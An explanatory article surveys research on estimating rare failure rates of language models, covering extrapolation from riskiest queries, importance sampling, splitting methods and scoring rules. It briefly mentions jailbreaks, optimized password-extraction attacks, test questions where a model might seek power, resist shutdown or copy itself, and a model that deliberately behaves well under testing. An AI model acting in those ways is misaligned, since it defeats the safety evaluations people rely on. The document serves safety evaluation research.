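Developers of language models, like weather forecasters, have trouble estimating how often rare events happen. A safety test usually contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in wide use answer billions a day. By the rule of three, 1,000 harmless answers show only that fewer than 3 in 1,000 are harmful, so there could still be nearly three million harmful answers per billion. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safety training, that fails thousands of times in testing and then works once in a million real attempts.

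Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method for forecasting rare failures in wide use from the same small test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how close each test query came to causing a failure and extrapolate from the closest ones.

### How close a query came

A language model normally picks each word at random, according to probabilities it computes, so the same query can produce a thousand refusals and one harmful answer. The elicitation probability $p$ of a query is the chance that a single sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A test that samples one answer per query records only whether that answer was harmful. If every answer is harmless, the results cannot distinguish a query with $p$ of 1 in 100 from one with $p$ of 1 in a billion.

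Language models often have a small but real probability of complying with a harmful request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 plainly harmful requests, with no jailbreaks. When they took only the most probable answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each, it complied at least once with 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) also found that models with similar scores on a few answers per prompt could fail at quite different rates under repeated sampling.

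Jones and colleagues forecast three risks for a deployment of $n$ queries with elicitation probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$:

- Worst-query risk is the largest of the $p_i$, roughly the success rate of the best jailbreak anyone tries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose $p_i$ is above a threshold $\tau$, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one answer:

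$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The three can differ widely. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the worst-query risk is negligible but the aggregate risk is 63%. In practice, much of the risk tends to come from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Developers therefore need to forecast $Q(n)$, the level of elicitation probability that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. A test of 1,000 queries gives rough estimates of $Q(100)$ and $Q(1{,}000)$, but a developer needs $Q(n)$ for $n$ of 1,000,000 or more.

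### A line through the ten riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues transform each elicitation probability into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with $p$ and has no upper limit, because $-\log p$ shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches 1. However far one extends a line drawn through these scores, it never leads to a probability above 100%. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. The method assumes that, among the riskiest queries,

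$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b, \qquad a<0$$

Setting $S=1/n$, solving for the score and undoing the transformation gives

$$-\log Q(n) = e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}$$

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies the minus-log probability by the same factor, which is less than 1. Jones and colleagues find $a$ and $b$ by fitting a least-squares line to the ten highest scores in the test.

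The justification comes from extreme value theory. Take the highest of many independent draws and rescale it suitably. If its distribution settles down at all as the number of draws grows, it settles into one of three families. In the Gumbel family, the chance that the maximum is no higher than $x$ is

$$\exp\!\left(-e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}\right)$$

When $x$ is large, the chance of exceeding it is close to $e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}$, and the logarithm of that is a straight line in $x$.

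Jones and colleagues argue by analogy for the Gumbel family over the other two. As developers train a model with more computing power, the logarithm of its average loss (which is itself a minus-log probability) falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing power. Drawing more queries and keeping the riskiest is, like training, a kind of search, so it might follow a similar law. They offer this as intuition rather than proof. The theorem also gives weaker support than it seems to, because maxima of normally distributed scores approach the Gumbel family too, even though the logarithm of a normal tail is curved. Only data can show whether the line stays straight far enough to be useful.

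Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% reach an elicitation probability of one in a million and the top 0.1% reach one in 10,000. The negative natural log of that probability falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The forecast is that it will keep falling by a third with each tenfold increase in the rarity of the queries.

| Queries at least this risky | Minus-log probability | Elicitation probability |
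|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | 1 in 15 |

The worst of 100,000 queries would thus produce a harmful answer about once in 60 tries, although nothing in the test came near that.

The same line gives the other two risks. About 1 query in 2.6 million would have an elicitation probability above 10%. Averaged over all queries, the chance of a harmful answer would be about 1.3 in a million. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would have a 99.9% chance of producing no harmful answers, while a million queries would have a 73% chance of producing at least one. Half of the expected harmful answers would come from the riskiest 1 query in 22,000, and a test of 1,000 would probably contain no query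 that risky.

### How good the forecasts were

For their main tests, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries about each, meant to draw out hazardous information. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models, which lack the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Sampling thousands of answers to every query would have taken too much computation, so in most tests $p$ was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes only a single pass through the model to calculate.

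They then drew small test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 other queries, and checked the forecasts against the actual results. For comparison, they also made forecasts with a log-normal method, which fits a normal curve to all the test scores instead of fitting a line to the highest ten. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. Its last two rows come from a second set of tests, in which the unwanted behaviour was choosing a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question.

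| Forecast | Line through top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, dangerous substances | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of any failure, dangerous substances | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst system prompt, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts above 50%, misaligned choices | 1.0 | 4.1 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very bad ones must account for most of the average. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Some error is unavoidable, because the worst of 90,000 queries depends partly on luck.

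The direction of the errors matters more to a developer than their average size. The line's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, and the log-normal method's in 72%. The line's error also fell from about 2 with 100 test queries to between 1.2 and 1.5 with 1,000. The log-normal method hardly improved, presumably because extra queries mostly add detail about the harmless majority.

In a smaller experiment without the fixed sentence, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a key term for the substance. The line's average error for the worst query was 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst query in the test would remain the worst. When no test query had reached a 50% probability of a harmful answer but some deployment query did, the line predicted this three times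 out of four. However, these probabilities were much higher than in the main tests, which limited how large the errors could be.

The multiple-choice tests used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model what role to play. Each question offered one acceptable action and one in which the model would seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The prompts assigned ordinary business, medical and sales roles, so the method does not depend on adversarial queries. But it had no clear advantage over the log-normal method when Jones and colleagues combined ten questions into one measure. They acknowledge that a choice between two written options may not reflect what a model would do in an open-ended task.

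They also tested a practical use of the forecasts, deciding whether to spend a fixed budget for attack queries on a cheap model or a better, more expensive one. The forecasts picked the right model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

### What ten points can support

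Jones and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and they call their reliance on ten scores a weakness. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, a slope estimated from the nine gaps between ten scores has a relative standard error of about a third. In the worked example, moving the slope one standard error either way changes the forecast from 1 in 60 to 1 in 23 or 1 in 210. Using more scores would reduce this noise but would also bring in ordinary queries, whose scores may not lie on the same line.

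How far the forecast extrapolates also matters. The largest deployments in these tests were less than a thousand times the size of the test set. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion extrapolates by a factor of a million, which is more than twice as far on a logarithmic scale. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold at that distance but did not have the resources to check.

Angell and colleagues object to measuring the probability of one fixed sentence, because a model can give the same dangerous information in many wordings, and the probability of one is a poor estimate of the probability of all. They instead estimated the probability of any harmful answer, using importance sampling to reduce the computation needed. They also found that the exact wording of a query matters a great deal. After an innocent rewording, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would comply with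 one request rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. An elicitation probability therefore applies only to a query's exact wording, so a test has to sample wordings as users would.

With these better probabilities, they could predict the chance that the worst query in a new set would exceed a given threshold. They had 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, and used 30% of the rewordings to forecast the rest. This was an easier test than Jones and colleagues' own, because the new set was only a little over twice the size of the old one and the random split put rewordings of practically every request in both sets.

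The whole forecast depends on the assumption that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. In the main experiments, one set of instructions generated all the queries about a given substance. Pernice and Aranguri suggest in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* that the regular pattern may reflect how prompts vary within such a dataset more than how the model behaves. If so, a slope measured on one collection of queries might not apply to another. Real attackers also change their queries once they see what works.

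Developers can get closer to the distribution of requests a model will receive after release by testing on real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, 2026) describes replaying past users' conversations with a new model before release. It also reports that public chat collections remain informative when outside researchers have no access to private logs. Replaying helps with what users already ask, but it cannot include jailbreaks invented after release.

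### When the test lacks a whole kind of query

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the errors of this forecast come from. For the highest score among the deployment queries, and leaving out a remainder that is small for some tails but not for all,

$$\text{forecast} - \text{actual} \approx T + C - G$$

The term $T$ is noise from the ranking of the scores, and on average it makes the forecast too high. The method treats the riskiest of 1,000 test queries as a 1-in-1,001 query, but averaged on a logarithmic scale it is about a 1-in-1,780 query. The tenth riskiest is treated as a 1-in-100 query and is about a 1-in-105 query. The fit therefore places the top scores too close together in rarity, and its line climbs too steeply. When the deployment is ten times the size of the test, this would make the worst query in the worked example look about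 twice as dangerous as it is. It may help explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high more often than too low.

The term $C$ comes from curvature. The line overshoots the scores if they level off at the far end of the tail and falls short if they accelerate.

The term $G$ is the dangerous one. Suppose 1 query in 100,000 uses a jailbreak that works well. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none of these, while a billion queries will contain about 10,000. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries. Even if those scores lie on a straight line, the line describes only ordinary queries, so the forecast is too low. A better statistical method would not help if the scores on ordinary queries carry no information about the jailbreak.

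A developer also cannot rule this out by showing that the test resembles deployment overall. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close on two standard measures and still differ by any amount in the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, once $n$ is large enough. Their proof adds a second, riskier population that makes up only 2 in $n$ of all queries, which barely affects an overall comparison but determines that score.

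Another test of the forecast used real user prompts: 85,601 English prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The risk was the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The test covered eleven open models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, with 44 test prompts each. For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the actual highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast, and this ratio showed no trend with model size.

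Picking the worst size for each model exaggerates the problem, and 44 prompts is a very small test. In a related analysis of the smallest Qwen model, forecasts for a deployment ten times the size of the test were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000, and clearly too high with 25,000. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that the scores have a ceiling and that the line extends beyond it, but they could not confirm this with their checks. The natural error can therefore be in either direction, and a developer could not tell which without the deployment data.

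### Training the model to fit the forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to change the model and leave the forecasting method alone. At each training step they split a large set of queries at random into a small "test" and a large "deployment". They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the first, compare it with the highest scores in the second, and adjust the model to reduce

$$\sum_j w_j\,(\text{forecast}_j - \text{actual}_j)^2$$

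where $j$ runs over the deployment scores that lie beyond the range of the test and $w_j$ are fixed weights. Because the rare kinds of query usually end up only in the large set, the model learns to bring their scores towards the line.

A model can also become more predictable by getting worse, if ordinary queries become about as risky as the dangerous ones. This happened in one run without safeguards, where the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks any part of an adjustment that would raise a query's risk score.

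The first experiment was a game in which a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were powerful attacks optimised against that model. A test of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing no such attacks, while nearly every deployment of 891 prompts contained at least one. On passwords the model had not trained on, the new training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Ordinary safety training, which simply lowers the probability of a leak, and correcting the forecast afterwards each cut the error by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 powers of ten.

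The second experiment used a simulated agent crossing a grid, where about 1 layout in 650 was full of traps. The new training did no better than ordinary training to earn more reward, with a factor of 14 compared with 15. After a simple correction to the forecasts, its factor was 52, compared with 26 for ordinary training. The new training also raised the agent's average reward and reduced its worst failures.

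Results on real prompts were much messier. The first runs on toxic WildChat prompts broke the models, although the probability of an offensive opening word fell by 47 to 83 powers of ten and the forecasts improved at all four model sizes. Given 16 ordinary prompts, the models checked at the three smaller sizes produced nothing usable, mostly strings of asterisks. The penalty meant to preserve normal behaviour had applied to the start of the model's hidden reasoning instead of the start of its reply. Ordinary safety training with the same penalty also broke the models. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count these runs as evidence for their method.

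A gentler version, which limits how far each score can move, did better on the same kind of prompts. It cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast on 33 of 40 sets of prompts held back from training. The models also answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. But in all 40 sets, at least one prompt became more likely to lead to an offensive word.

### Predictable failure and safe failure

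Accurate forecasts of harmful answers make a model safer only if someone acts on them, by delaying a release, adding a filter or limiting who can use the model. A model that complies with every harmful request is perfectly predictable but still unsafe. Forecasts are still worth having because they help a developer decide whether a risk is acceptable, such as the worst query in a billion getting a harmful answer half the time. A developer can't make that decision using a forecast that is wrong by a factor of 200.

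Forecasts that err on the side of caution may not be harmless. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an earlier version of the same work, describes over-prediction as the error that favours safety. The later version penalises over-prediction and under-prediction equally in training, on the grounds that developers cannot rely on a margin of unknown size. That seems right, and it would be better to forecast accurately and then add a stated margin.

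Training a model to lower a risk score also makes a low score weaker evidence that the risk is low. In the password game, the score covered only the first word of the reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later on. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of several four-billion-parameter models. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them only after the first word. The models with the new training never leaked it. That is a real improvement, but by the rule of three it only shows that the leak rate is below about 1 in 2,700 for replies of that kind, which is very far from the reductions of 40 powers of ten that the score alone implies.

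The method also needs examples of the rare queries during training. In one variant of the password game, the test sets contained only the mildest kind of prompt and the deployment sets contained all the others. Training still cut the error by a factor of about 59, but the training data included samples of the harsher prompts. A developer with such samples could also test the model on them directly. The method helps later, when the developer needs repeated forecasts from small tests of the same kinds of query. Neither the original forecast nor the retrained model offers any assurance about a kind of attack that nobody has thought of yet.

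## One failure in 100,000: sampling the inputs where language models fail

Jones and colleagues extrapolated from their riskiest queries because the failures that worried them were too rare to sample. A tester who can list the possible inputs in advance can instead use importance sampling, which means testing failure-prone inputs more often than they occur in use and then weighting the results to match the inputs' natural frequency.

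Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used it to estimate how often language models get easy arithmetic problems wrong. Their standard was 99.999% reliability, which engineers call five nines. A model at that level makes about 10 mistakes in a million answers, and a model at 99.9% makes about 1,000. A benchmark of 1,000 questions barely separates them, because the first model gets a perfect score 99% of the time and the second gets one 37% of the time.

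Uniform testing is equally likely to select any input, however difficult. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, it takes 10 million tests to produce the 100 or so failures needed for a 10% relative standard error.

### Mistakes that cluster

Kim and colleagues adapted nine templates from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, and varied the names and numbers to get roughly 100,000 versions of each. One template describes a juggler who has some balls, a fraction of which are golf balls, and a fraction of the golf balls are blue. They gave each version to a model several times and counted a failure if the most common answer was wrong or if there was a tie for most common.

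The failures were concentrated on very few inputs. When gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, ran with low reasoning effort, 82% of its failures on the juggling problem came when the second fraction was 2/7. There are 31 possible fractions, so the model failed about 137 times as often on problems with 2/7 as on the others. On a sugar-and-water problem, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's mistakes came when the ratio ended in one cup of water. The model tended to convert cups into teaspoons instead of using the ratio.

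The clustering was stronger with larger votes, because voting removes random slips but not the mistakes a model makes repeatedly. On one problem about harvesting fruit, practically every failure of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's 16-answer vote involved multiplying 35 by 43, according to the published statistics. That pair of numbers appears in 1 in 540 versions of the problem, and the vote was wrong on about half of those versions.

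### Why weighting removes the bias

Let $P(z)$ be the probability of input $z$ in use, and $r(z)$ the chance that the model fails on it. The failure rate is $\mu=\sum_z P(z)\,r(z)$. The tester draws $n$ inputs from another distribution, $Q$, sets $f_i=1$ for a failure and 0 otherwise, and calculates

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\,\frac{P(z_i)}{Q(z_i)}$$

A failure on an input that is ten times as common in the test as in use counts as a tenth of a failure. The expected value of each term is

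$$\sum_z Q(z)\,r(z)\,\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}=\sum_z P(z)\,r(z)=\mu$$

so the estimate is unbiased for any $Q$ that gives every failing input some chance of selection. Since $f_i^2=f_i$, the variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac1n\left[\sum_z \frac{P(z)^2\,r(z)}{Q(z)}-\mu^2\right]$$

An input that can fail adds a great deal to this sum if it is much rarer in the test than in use.

Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 uses, and 1% of inputs hold 90% of the failures. Those inputs fail 0.9% of the time, and the rest about once in 100,000. If half the tests go to the risky 1%, each failure there has a weight of $0.01/0.5=0.02$, and each failure elsewhere has a weight of $0.99/0.5=1.98$. The sum in the variance is

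$$0.00009\times0.02+0.00001\times1.98=0.0000216$$

Uniform testing gives a variance of 0.0001, so the variance falls by a factor of only 4.6. The ordinary inputs account for a tenth of the failures but 92% of the remaining variance, because each of their failures has 99 times the weight of a failure among the other inputs.

| Share of tests on the risky 1% | Variance compared with uniform testing |
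|---|---|
| 1% (uniform testing) | the same |
| 23% (the best split) | 6.0 times smaller |
| 50% | 4.6 times smaller |
| 90% | the same |
| 99% | 9.9 times larger |

Giving 90% of the tests to the inputs with 90% of the failures thus does not reduce the number of tests needed. The variance is smallest when $Q(z)$ is proportional to $P(z)\sqrt{r(z)}$. Kim and colleagues give $P(z)\,r(z)$ as the best choice, which is true only if each input either always fails or never does. Large reductions in variance are possible only when nearly all the failures come from a small share of the inputs. If the risky 1% held 99% of the failures, splitting the tests evenly would cut the variance by a factor of 25, and if it held all of them, by a factor of 50.

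### Learning where to test

The tester doesn't know in advance which 1% is risky. Kim and colleagues find it with the cross-entropy method, a technique from the 1990s for simulating rare events. It begins with uniform testing. After each round, the program uses only the failures, weights them by $P/Q$, and calculates how often each value of each parameter appears among them. It then moves the testing distribution a tenth of the way towards those frequencies. After ten rounds, the program mixes some uniform testing back in (10%, 30% or 50%). With 10%, no failure can have a weight above 10.

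The method treats the parameters as independent, so it can learn to favour 35 and to favour 43, but it can't learn to favour them only when they occur together. It also relies on luck to find its first failure. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and each round has 10,000 tests, there is a 37% chance that all ten rounds find no failures and the method is still sampling uniformly at the end.

### What the study measured

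The table gives selected results for votes of 16 answers. The last column shows how many times more tests uniform sampling would need for an equally narrow interval.

| Model | Problem | Failure rate (99% interval) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Fruit harvest | 0.0953% ± 0.0014 | 156 times |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Fish lengths | 0.0614% ± 0.0015 | 16 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Fish lengths | 0.0328% ± 0.0017 | 5.3 times |
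| gpt-oss-20b | Fish lengths | 0.0254% ± 0.0019 | 3.8 times |
| gpt-oss-20b | Juggling | 0.0517% ± 0.0027 | 2.8 times |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Dice | 7.21% ± 0.05 | 1.9 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Popcorn | 2.59% ± 0.04 | none |

On the fish problem, all three models answer correctly more than 99.9% of the time, but Qwen fails 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss. The intervals are narrow enough to establish that difference.

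The 156-fold saving is exceptional, and it depends on taking a vote among 16 answers. When the vote used only four, Gemini failed nine times as often on the same problem and the saving was 6%. Kim and colleagues expect their method to help less with unclustered errors, which are the kind someone gets when they ask a chatbot a question once.

They also picked the best settings after the fact. They tried many test sizes and kept those whose intervals contained the true rate in 98 to 100% of repetitions, a check that requires knowing the true rate. They knew it because they had stored 16 to 40 answers to every version of each problem, and they simulated tests by drawing from this store. This is a reasonable way to evaluate a method, but a tester without such a store should expect to save less.

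The lowest nonzero failure rate they measured was 0.017%, or 17 in 100,000. Some combinations of model and template had no failures, and for these they report an upper limit of 0.00053%, which would satisfy five nines. That is the exact 99% limit for a million failure-free tests, but the million tests reused about 100,000 problems. Counting each problem once raises the limit to 0.0053%, which is about five times too high for five nines.

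### When the sampler misses a failing region

Suppose failures again occur once in 10,000 uses, but all in two small groups of inputs. The first group makes up 0.5% of inputs and accounts for 40% of the failures. The second accounts for the other 60% and was missed in the learning rounds. The tester runs 10,000 tests, with 90% on inputs from the first group and 10% on inputs drawn uniformly from all inputs.

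The first group produces about 72 failures, enough for a relative standard error of 12%. The 1,000 uniform tests have a 94% chance of producing no failure from the second group. The tester then reports about 0.4 failures per 10,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.49, although the true rate is 1. The tester cannot see the problem in the data, because the interval reflects only the variation among failures that the sampler found. In the other 6% of cases, the tests find a failure from the second group, which has a weight of 10 and raises the estimate to at least 10.4. The estimates still average exactly 1 over many repetitions, so the estimator is unbiased even though almost every estimate is far too low.

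This has happened in practice to methods that alter a model so that the failure becomes common, collect failures from the altered model, and use them to estimate the original model's failure rate. Angell and colleagues make this estimate by importance sampling, and keep the altered model close to the original so that a few answers do not receive most of the weight.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) compared weighted estimates with direct counts for models that sometimes write insecure code. In one case, direct sampling found 21 failures, a rate of 1.2 per 10,000. The weighted estimate was 1.3% of that rate, with an interval from 0.8% to 2%. The altered model failed often enough, but it produced none of the failing programs that the real model wrote. In another case, one rare failure did appear, and the estimate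 was 11 times too high.

Their preferred method instead extrapolates from the altered model back to the real one, assuming that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line. On the case with 21 failures, the extrapolated rate was 1.3 times the rate found by direct counting. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three, but one was about eight times too low and another five times too high. No theorem guarantees that the line is straight, and it is known to bend once failures become very common.

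### Where the problem came from

Wu and Hilton (2024) formulated this problem in its present form in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The tester has to estimate the probability that a model's output has a given yes-or-no property, over an exactly specified distribution of inputs, when random sampling would almost never produce such an output.

They worked with tiny models of one to four layers and inputs such as strings of random English words. The rare event was a particular token (a word or part of one) being the model's top choice to come next. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model to establish the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, then gave each estimation method the equivalent of 65,536 runs.

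Importance sampling gave the best estimates. The other method, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the numbers inside the network and uses the tail of that distribution to estimate the probability of the rare output. Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling works only if a search finds inputs on which the model fails.

Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, an essay from the group where both worked, explains why that matters. A model that deliberately behaved well in testing might fail so rarely that no search would find a failure. In the essay's example, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active together. If each is active 1% of the time and they are independent, the probability is $10^{-40}$, which can be calculated without seeing an example. The calculation depends on the features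 being independent, and features in a trained network are often related.

Most later work studies randomness in the model's answers rather than in its inputs. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used methods from statistical physics to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. Kim and colleagues study both kinds of randomness by varying the problem and sampling several answers to each version.

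### Scoring an estimate of one in a billion

To compare these methods, researchers need a score for estimates of tiny probabilities. Squared error is proper, in the sense used for weather forecasts, but it works poorly here. If the true rate is one in a billion, estimates of zero and two in a billion get the same tiny penalty. In an average over many events, the most common ones also dominate the score.

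Wu and Hilton used a proper score that depends only on the ratio of the true probability $q$ to the estimate $\hat q$:

$$\frac{q}{\hat q}-\ln\frac{q}{\hat q}-1$$

This is infinite when the estimate is zero, and importance sampling returns zero whenever it finds no failures. They got around this by passing every method's estimates through a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a tester in the field would not have those. Their replacement is

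$$\int_q^{\hat q}\frac{t-q}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite at zero, and $\alpha$ sets how much worse it is to guess too low than too high. The score is proper because the integral is zero when $\hat q=q$ and positive otherwise. With $\varepsilon=0$, setting $\alpha=0$ gives half the squared error and $\alpha=2$ gives Wu and Hilton's score. The table shows penalties for a true rate of one in a billion, rescaled so that only relative errors matter.

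| Score | Ten times too low | Ten times too high | Estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.81 | 81 | 1 |
| New score, $\alpha=1.5$ | 2.9 | 3.0 | 30 |
| Wu and Hilton's score | 6.7 | 1.4 | infinite |

The choice of $\alpha$ affects which method performs best. Parulekar and Liu's estimator generally did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized more, the best activation-extrapolation method did better, mainly because it tends to overestimate. An overestimate is often the less harmful mistake in a safety decision, so this ranking is legitimate, but a tester should choose $\alpha$ before seeing how it affects the ranking.

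The "true" probabilities are uncertain too. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so the estimate has a relative standard error of 48%.

### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Parulekar and Liu's estimator belongs to a second family of methods, which reach a rare event in stages. Give each case a score $s$ that rises as it gets closer to failure, and choose levels $L_1<L_2<\dots<L_K$, where reaching $L_K$ means failure. Then

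$$\Pr(s\ge L_K)=\Pr(s\ge L_1)\prod_{k=2}^{K}\Pr(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1})$$

Five steps with a probability of one in ten each make one in 100,000. If each step uses $N$ independent cases, the squared relative error of the product is about

$$\sum_{k=1}^{5}\frac{1-0.1}{0.1\,N}=\frac{45}{N}$$

Reaching a 10% error therefore requires 4,500 cases per step, or 22,500 in all, compared with 10 million for uniform testing. The actual reduction is smaller because the cases are not independent.

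Adaptive multilevel splitting sets its levels as it runs. It discards the cases with the lowest scores, replaces them with copies of the remaining cases, and shifts the copies at random, rejecting any shift that would drop a copy below the current level. Small shifts are hard to make in text because changing one word can have a large effect. Parulekar and Liu therefore shift the numbers inside the network just before it chooses a word. The drawbacks are that some of the resulting internal states may not correspond to any possible text, and that the estimate depends on a distribution fitted to the states that real inputs produce.

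Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, split answers into copies while the model is still writing them. They start many answers to the same prompt, each with an equal share of the total weight. Every few words, they pause and group similar partial answers. Each group continues with about the same number of answers, so a small group that may be heading for a failure gets more copies and a large harmless one gets fewer.

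If a group has total weight $W$ and gets $m$ places, the program fills each place by choosing a partial answer with probability $w_i/W$, and gives the copy a weight of $W/m$. The expected weight passed on from answer $i$ is

$$m\times\frac{w_i}{W}\times\frac{W}{m}=w_i$$

so the final estimate is unbiased however poor the grouping is. The grouping affects only the variance, but it affects that a great deal. Liu and colleagues tested prompts on which a small story model rarely turns toxic. For one with a rate of about 1.24 in 100,000, their best grouping, based on the model's internal state in the early stages, was worth 2.16 times as many ordinary samples. Grouping by a toxicity score throughout was worth only 0.38 times as many, and random grouping 0.18. Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation of a single run was larger than the rate itself.

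They also rank methods by how close each method's average came to the reference rate, with errors as small as 1%. But the reference rate comes from 13 toxic stories in about a million, and its exact 95% interval runs from 0.66 to 2.1 in 100,000, so differences of a few per cent are meaningless.

A clearer advantage is that every answer comes from the unaltered model. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of toxicity after sampling, their main estimates stayed within about 3% of the reference, while estimates from two methods tuned to the old definition were off by about 60%.

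### A known mix of inputs and a reliable judge

Kim and colleagues' failure rates apply to inputs in which 2/7 is as common as 1/2. If real users asked about 2/7 in only one of every 1,000 juggling problems, instead of one in 31, the failure rate of gpt-oss on that template would fall by almost four-fifths with no change to the model. A tester who later learns how often users send each input can recompute the weights without running new tests, provided the sampler covered the inputs that matter.

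All these methods also need a program that decides whether each answer is a failure. For the arithmetic problems, a formula gives the right answer. Ordinary benchmarks have errors in their answer keys, so *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) revised a set of benchmarks and looked for the hardest ones on which a model scores 100%. For harmful or insecure answers, the judge is often another model, and its mistakes can easily outnumber the actual failures.

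Suppose a model fails in 0.001% of its answers, and a judge catches every failure but wrongly flags 0.1% of good answers. In a million answers, the judge would flag 10 real failures and about 1,000 good answers, so the measured failure rate would be about 0.101%, or 101 times the true rate. Missed failures matter much less, since a judge that missed a tenth of them would still catch 9 of the 10.

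To subtract the false alarms, the tester would have to know their rate very precisely. Estimating the failure rate to within 10% requires a false-alarm rate accurate to one part in 1,000. Measuring it that accurately takes about a million false alarms, and therefore about a billion good answers that someone has confirmed to be good. Having people check all 1,010 flagged answers is far less work.

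Importance sampling gives an unbiased estimate of how often the judge raises an alarm, including false alarms, so it does not remove the problem. In the first round of the cross-entropy method, 99% of the apparent failures would be false alarms. If these clustered on certain inputs, the program would learn to test where the judge is unreliable instead of where the model fails.

The Alignment Research Center assumes a detector that a useful model would almost never set off, and says it does not know how to build one. If harmless outputs set off the detector more often than a dangerous model fails, the dangerous model and a safe one will have nearly the same measured failure rate.

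## Safety tests before release: comparing models with low failure rates

Developers test a new model before release and compare its failure rate with those of earlier models. When two rates are both low, telling them apart can take far more tests than measuring either one.

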